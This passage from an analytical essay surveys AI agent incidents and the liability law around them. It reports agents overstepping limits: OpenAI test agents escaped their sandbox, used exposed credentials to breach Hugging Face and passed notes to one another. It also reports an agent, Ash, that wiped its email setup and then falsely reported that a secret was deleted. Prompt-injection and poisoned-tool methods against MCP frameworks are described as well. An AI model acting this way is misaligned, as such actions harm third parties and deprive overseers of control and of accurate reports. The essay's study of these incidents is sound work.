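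Cline could therefore have prevented the release by deleting the right token, even after a successful injection. The post-mortem also explains what an attacker could do with an injection, but does not identify the report that did it. In a post that the AI Incident Database (2026) lists with the case, Khan says he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline drawn partly from public archives, includes test reports that another account opened and closed in a period ending on 31 January, and attributes them to the attacker. Even so, The Hacker News (2026) said it was unclear who had breached the package. The flaw and the timing make it reasonable to infer that the thief got the token through an injection, but the post-mortem does not document the theft itself.

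### The Hugging Face intrusion

An agent can also do serious harm when no outsider has injected anything. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack computers, with some of their usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out of their test environment, found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes these actions to the agents' attempts to solve the test tasks, because they thought Hugging Face might have useful material. The agents shared credentials and techniques through notes they left in an internal software service, so they were acting partly on text from other agents. But an investigator who searched only for an attacker's hidden instruction would have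 missed the cause. OpenAI had also missed a chance to intervene on 27 June, when its monitoring flagged suspicious scanning of its network and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### What case reports can establish

The people who know most about these incidents often have an interest in how others see them. Bankr's founder, the anonymous operator, Cline and OpenAI all had records that outsiders lacked. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) ranks accounts by the parties involved, regulators and standards bodies above press reports, and does not accept unverified AI-generated summaries as proof. This order is sensible for establishing what happened, but it puts an involved company's own account in the top group. Raftari acknowledges this and does not claim forensic independence for the study, since participants wrote much of the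 public record.

A review by outsiders can also have gaps. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. The agents had begun leaving each other notes in May, before that period. Raftari describes a different gap in Anthropic's review of its own test records, which it carried out after its models had reached real companies' systems. The company first disclosed three incidents and found a fourth only when it examined sessions the review had left out.

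Press accounts introduce further mistakes. Shambaugh writes that the news site Ars Technica admitted it had attributed AI-generated quotations to him in an article about the attack on his reputation.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, measured how often public reports of agent incidents needed correcting. They collected 253 incidents and had AI agents check each one against the most detailed source available, such as a company's post-mortem. The sources confirmed 168 records as they stood. Another 76 needed corrections, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two came from a headline that said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

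They then went further and tested whether the cause named in a report could produce the harm. Their method, called ROGUE-AI, builds two offline copies of the situation that differ only in the blamed hazard, and runs agents in both. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

One replication concerns a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. According to the report, the deletion happened because development work and the live site shared a database. Current models deleted the live data in about half of the sessions in the copy with the shared database, but in none of the 15 sessions in the copy where the tests used a temporary database.

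Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89%. Agents running on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it. So in most cases the named cause could produce the reported harm, although most individual runs ended safely. A single harmless replay is therefore weak evidence against a report, and even 15 harmless sessions in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

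A replication cannot show that the named cause produced the original incident. Wang and colleagues had no access to the companies' logs, and when a report left out a detail such as the model, they used a neutral default. Anyone replicating the Grok transfer this way would have to write a substitute for the deleted message. The result would show whether such a message could work on the tested models, but not whether Grok translated the original or obeyed it.

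Injections caused few of the harmful incidents in the collection. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, and in these the agent had usually done its task but missed an ordinary hazard. On all five models, replications without an attacker also caused more harm than replications of prompt injection. But the collection does not show how often injections cause harm in general, because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. People notice a deleted database quickly, but a user may never learn that their assistant has hidden an important email.

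## How vendors and the law divide responsibility

After an incident, companies choose their words knowing that someone may sue them. Shaikh and Montaruli got some answers without waiting for an incident, by privately reporting weaknesses from their MCP study to the organisations that could fix them. They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
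|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the MCP software kit | A server that changes its tools after the user has accepted them | The host application should review tool calls |
| LangChain, first report | Whether data from a server is authentic | The library is meant to pass on exactly what the server supplies |
| LangChain, second report | Tool calls that skip the check on the format of their arguments | The software works as intended |
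| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | A tool whose argument format changes | The attacker must already control a server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
| deepset, which makes the Haystack framework | Poisoned tool descriptions | Users should vet an outside server like any other outside service |

deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation. Microsoft's reply does not apply to AG2, the framework with the lowest attack rate in the study, because AG2 is a separate project run by a community of developers.

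### Why a library might leave the text alone

LangChain's library passes text from a server to a model without information about what the user wants. If it filtered that text, it would face the same problem as Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which flagged legitimate advice about using a second tool. Deleting such advice would break tools that work properly. The operator knows more, including what the agent is for and where its mail should go, so it is better placed to decide which actions to allow.

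The MCP maintainers have good reason to want the host to review each tool call. The protocol lets a server notify the client when its tools change, but a malicious server could change them without sending the notice.

This argument doesn't cover every report. A framework can compare hashes of tool descriptions without knowing the user's intentions or relying on a notice from the server. Checking that a tool call's arguments have the declared format is just as mechanical. The format check would not stop many injections, since a request to email a file to a stranger can be well formed. But LangChain can't justify skipping it by saying that hostile text is hard to recognise.

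Microsoft and deepset's position suits a company that writes its own servers, but it is less suited to one that installs them from a public registry, because a server can change after it passes inspection, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. The position also doesn't address the support-ticket attack, in which the hostile text came from a customer. The company could have vetted its ticket system and mail tool thoroughly and found nothing wrong with either.

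Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that the parties responsible for each layer pass the duty to protect the agent to another layer, and none accepts it. They add that the MCP specification sets no mandatory rules for handling tool descriptions, and that no model provider's service contract guarantees a level of resistance to injections. Operators therefore rely on resistance that could change with the next model update.

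Their evidence for the first part is weaker than the conclusion suggests. None of the five reports was about a model, so no model provider had the chance to accept or refuse responsibility. They interpret LangChain's replies as leaving the problem to model providers, but in the sentences they quote, LangChain says only that the library is the wrong place for validation. Microsoft and deepset did assign responsibility, to whoever chooses the servers. The replies show that these vendors expect the operator to take responsibility, and an operator may not learn of this until after an incident.

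Shaikh and Montaruli recommend more definite duties. Frameworks would ask for approval of new or changed tool descriptions, and operators would accept only tools with a valid signature from a known publisher. They also want the protocol to label each piece of text as a description or an instruction. The label would help only if the client enforced it, since a malicious server could mark its instructions as descriptions.

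### A full record and no agreed culprit

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) asked in *Agents of Chaos* who should answer for the damage after an attack, whereas the vendors were arguing about who should prevent one. In their live trial, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, with email, a chat server, lasting memory and unrestricted power to run commands. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. The trial was meant to show that certain failures can happen, so its eleven main case studies don't report how often they do.

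In the first case, a researcher, Natalie, asked her colleague Chris's agent, Ash, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but when she kept pressing, it raised the possibility of resetting its whole email account. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her. Ash then wiped its email setup, which Chris had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris found the email was still in the mailbox on the mail company's website.

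Shapira and colleagues name five candidates for blame. One is the agent itself, but elsewhere they use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, which leaves four candidates.

| Party | For holding it responsible | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Natalie, who made the request | She pressed for the deletion and approved the reset twice | Ash suggested the reset, and the trial invited people to test the agents |
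| Chris, the owner | He could have limited whose requests Ash carried out | He knew nothing about this request |
| The framework's developers | OpenClaw let someone other than the owner trigger a destructive command | The researchers chose to run it without restrictions on tools |
| The model provider | Its training produced a model that gave way under pressure | It did not choose the agent's permissions |

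Shapira and colleagues ask whether the framework's developers are at fault for giving the agent unrestricted access to commands. But in describing their setup, they list that access among the project's choices, which shifts some of the responsibility from the developers to the people who ran the trial.

The researchers do not say who was responsible, and they write that psychology, philosophy and law would each approach the question differently. They ask builders and operators to state what human oversight exists and what it can realistically achieve. The case is useful here because very little evidence is missing. The researchers published the chat logs, the owner and the requester worked together, and nobody disputes who wrote what. The remaining disagreement is about what each party owed the others, which a better log would not resolve.

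Shapira and colleagues expect tracing to become harder when one agent's output sets off another's actions. In a later case, someone other than an agent's owner planted a link in the agent's memory to a "constitution", a set of rules he could edit from outside. The agent shared the link with a second agent without being asked. Anyone judging harm by the second agent would have to consider two owners and possibly two model providers.

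### Many hands

Helen Nissenbaum described this difficulty for ordinary software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She borrowed the phrase "many hands" from political theory to describe harms that involve so many people that none of them fits the usual idea of a person to blame. One may have done too little, and another may have had no way of knowing how the parts would be combined. She also warned about people blaming the computer and companies owning software while disclaiming liability for it. Her remedies included a clear standard of care for software developers, and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody can prove the producer was careless.

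Many AI products are now chains of services from different companies, with data passing between them while they run. Each company can see its immediate suppliers and customers but little beyond them. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call this limit the "accountability horizon" in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). In the support-ticket example, the mail tool's developer cannot see the ticket, and the model provider may not know what the company promised its customers.

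The comparison with many hands is incomplete because members of one project team can be made to answer to the same manager, while companies in a supply chain answer to each other mainly through contracts. A small operator usually has to accept a large provider's terms.

### "The AI did it"

Air Canada tried an excuse close to the one Nissenbaum had warned about. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could claim the discount after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip.

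In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Other courts need not follow this small-claims decision. The case also involved no attacker, so the tribunal did not have to consider what the airline would owe if a stranger had planted the chatbot's false answer.

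Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or argue that someone else was at fault. In the support-ticket example, the company could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to send the file, but it could bring evidence about the attacker, the model provider and the filter's vendor. Ordinary law still governs how responsibility is divided between the companies.

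### The EU's product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), imposes strict liability. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 set that exact date.

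The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version lawmakers approved, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Its preamble specifies that this includes software accessed over the internet, and it treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

The directive covers only certain losses, so the support-ticket example must be changed to show how it works. Suppose the company also stores photographs for private customers, and the injected paragraph makes the agent delete another customer's albums instead of emailing a file. There is no backup, and that customer pays a firm €3,000 to recover the pictures.

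The company would probably count as the agent's manufacturer, since the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or presents it under their own name. A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component it built into the product, so the customer could sue the company without showing whether the model, the framework or the filter was at fault. The customer could also sue the maker of a defective component if it made the whole agent defective.

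If several companies are liable, the customer can claim the full €3,000 from any of them but can't collect it twice. This rule, called joint and several liability, protects the customer if one company is bankrupt or hard to reach. No contract can reduce what a liable company owes the injured person.

A manufacturer's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) applies this rule to a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product, and the injected ticket looks like the same kind of case. However, a court may reduce the compensation if the customer's own fault contributed to the damage.

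### What counts as a defective agent

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The companies would probably disagree most about whether the product was defective. The model provider could argue that no model resists every injection, so nobody is entitled to expect one that does. The customer could reply that people are entitled to expect an agent that can't delete one person's photographs because of another person's ticket. Fixed permissions can prevent that deletion even if the model follows the injected instructions.

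Several of the directive's rules favour the customer. A court has to consider how other products are likely to affect the product in question, as well as any required protection against cyberattacks. The preamble says that a warning does not make a defective product safe. A vendor may persuade a developer who reports a bug by citing documentation that calls all servers "trusted", as AutoGen's does, but this would be a weak defence against someone who has lost their photographs.

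When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court also has to consider any failure to prevent it. The preamble's example is a smoke alarm, and a guardrail filter sold to stop injections is arguably similar. Under the directive, a missed injection is only one of the circumstances to consider, so it doesn't automatically make the filter defective, but the vendor can't dismiss it as a mere failure to act.

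A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. That would be difficult for prompt injection, which has had a name since 2022. The defense doesn't cover a known weakness just because nobody knows how to fix it.

Component makers also have a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the instructions its manufacturer gave them. The model provider could use this defence by pointing to the company's decision to let an agent that reads strangers' tickets delete files, but it would have to prove that the fault lay there.

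Free and open-source software falls outside the directive unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a business. Several agent frameworks are open source, and companies back some of them, so a court would have to look at how the operator obtained each one. A company that builds a volunteer project's defective component into a commercial agent can be liable, but the volunteers can't.

### When nobody can prove the stage

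The customer in this example starts with no log. Under the European Union's directive, a customer who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. According to the preamble, the company may also have to compile new documents. If it fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

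Other presumptions cover cases where the evidence exists but proves too little:

- The court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The preamble includes a product that lacks the logging the law requires.
- It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- Once a defect is established, it presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
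- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proving them is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The last of these matters most for agents. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity. A claimant has to give arguments that the difficulties exist, but does not have to prove them or explain how the AI system works inside. The company can contest the difficulties and try to rebut any presumption.

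The customer may not need to prove an injection. An investigator wants to know whether the agent deleted the albums because of the ticket or through its own mistake, but either explanation could show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The claim would depend on whether an unsafe agent, with or without an attacker, probably deleted the pictures. A 37.5% probability of necessity for the injection, as in the earlier example, would therefore not necessarily defeat the claim.

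The presumptions differ between member states because each state has to write the directive into its own law. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith who write for companies defending such claims, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by September and twelve more states had drafts. The Finnish and Swedish drafts dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which may make the test easier for claimants to meet. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this and expect that courts may have to decide.

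Countries also differ on whether a company that nobody has sued must disclose evidence. The customer might sue only the support company, while the model provider holds the logs of the model calls. The directive leaves this to national law. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that Germany's new act, published on 27 October 2026, lets a court order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers. But a third party may withhold its trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective. A German court could therefore order the provider to disclose its logs and still not get all of them.

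### Losses the directive leaves out

The original support-ticket case falls outside these rules because the agent leaked a file instead of destroying one. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Its preamble distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data and states that an invasion of privacy or a purely economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. Money an agent sends to a fraudster would probably count as a purely economic loss.

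Only people, not companies, can claim, and they can't claim for property they use exclusively for work. The rule for data is stricter, since the preamble excludes data a person uses for work even part of the time. A freelancer could claim for a damaged laptop used for both work and family photographs, but not for a deleted address book used for both. These exclusions rule out claims for most of the harms in business use of agents, such as leaked customer lists and deleted company databases.

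People with such losses have to use other laws, many of which require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove when AI was involved, but later withdrew it. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal in October 2026, after members of the European Parliament called for the directive's revival. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split over the issue among the parties that usually support the Commission's president. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament, discusses the gap left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a chain of AI suppliers.

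Italy acted ahead of a European rule with Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, the decree gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the responsible party's insurer. In the UK, the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products. UK law on this has not changed yet, and Legal 500 expects the commission's final report in late 2027.

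### Logs, suppliers and incident reports

A claimant can obtain a log only if somebody kept it. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to record events automatically. The providers of these systems, and the organisations that use them, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider is the company that supplies the finished system, which may not be the company that trained the model.

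The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its duties. Makers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The developer of an open-source framework may therefore not need such an agreement with the operator, even if the framework assembles every prompt.

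A provider must report a serious incident once it finds a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning about the incident. It does not have to identify the stage responsible before reporting. Before informing the authorities, it also may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. That rule would discourage a company from repairing an agent before anyone could replay the failure.

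These duties are not yet much use to investigators. As Mondaq explains, a regulation in force since July 2026 postponed the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for standalone software in listed fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. The recruiter's agent that scores CVs would probably fall under these rules, but an ordinary customer-support agent would not, because support is not a listed field.

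Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. This duty applies to the company that trained the model and does not require the support company to keep a log of its tickets.

The Cyber Resilience Act already applies more widely. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for a first warning and 72 hours for a full notification. The vendors' replies to Shaikh and Montaruli could matter here, because a framework maker that regards passing on poisoned text as intended behaviour may argue that there is no weakness to report. Either the operator would then report the incident or nobody would.

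### The support ticket in two rounds of claims

In the original example, the customer whose file went to a stranger would first turn to data-protection law, if the customer is a person and the file contains personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the company that decides why and how to use the data must protect it. A person can claim compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of that duty. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

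In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency has to prove its security was appropriate. It also held that the agency could not escape liability merely because outsiders had carried out the theft. The case did not involve an AI agent, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily. The support company would have to justify the permissions it gave the agent and the lack of an approval step. The customer would not have to prove whether the model or the filter failed, but would still have to prove the harm.

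If the customer is another business, it cannot claim data-protection compensation or use the Product Liability Directive, so it would probably rely on its contract with the support company. The company might invoke a clause limiting its liability, which it could not do against the owner of the deleted photographs.

The stage that caused the harm starts to matter when the support company has paid and wants some of the money back. To recover from the model provider, the company would have to show that the model fell short of what the provider had promised or the law required. Shaikh and Montaruli found no provider that guarantees resistance to injections. A claim against the filter's vendor would depend largely on what the vendor sold the filter to catch. The mail tool's developer has the strongest defence, because its tool worked as it should.

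In the version with the deleted photographs, the company could seek repayment from any component maker that was also liable to the customer. The directive leaves the details to national law, and its presumptions are for people seeking compensation for their own damage. A presumption of defect that helped the customer's claim against the company may therefore be unavailable when the company seeks repayment. The company could also have waived its claim by contract, since the directive upholds an agreement not to seek repayment from a small software firm.

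The company can also sue whoever wrote the ticket, if it can find them and they have the money to pay. Otherwise, the company bears any losses it cannot prove its suppliers are liable for. A traceback that ties the email to the injected paragraph would help the company rule out an unprompted mistake, but to recover its losses from a supplier, it would also need to show that the supplier had failed to meet a contract or a legal standard.
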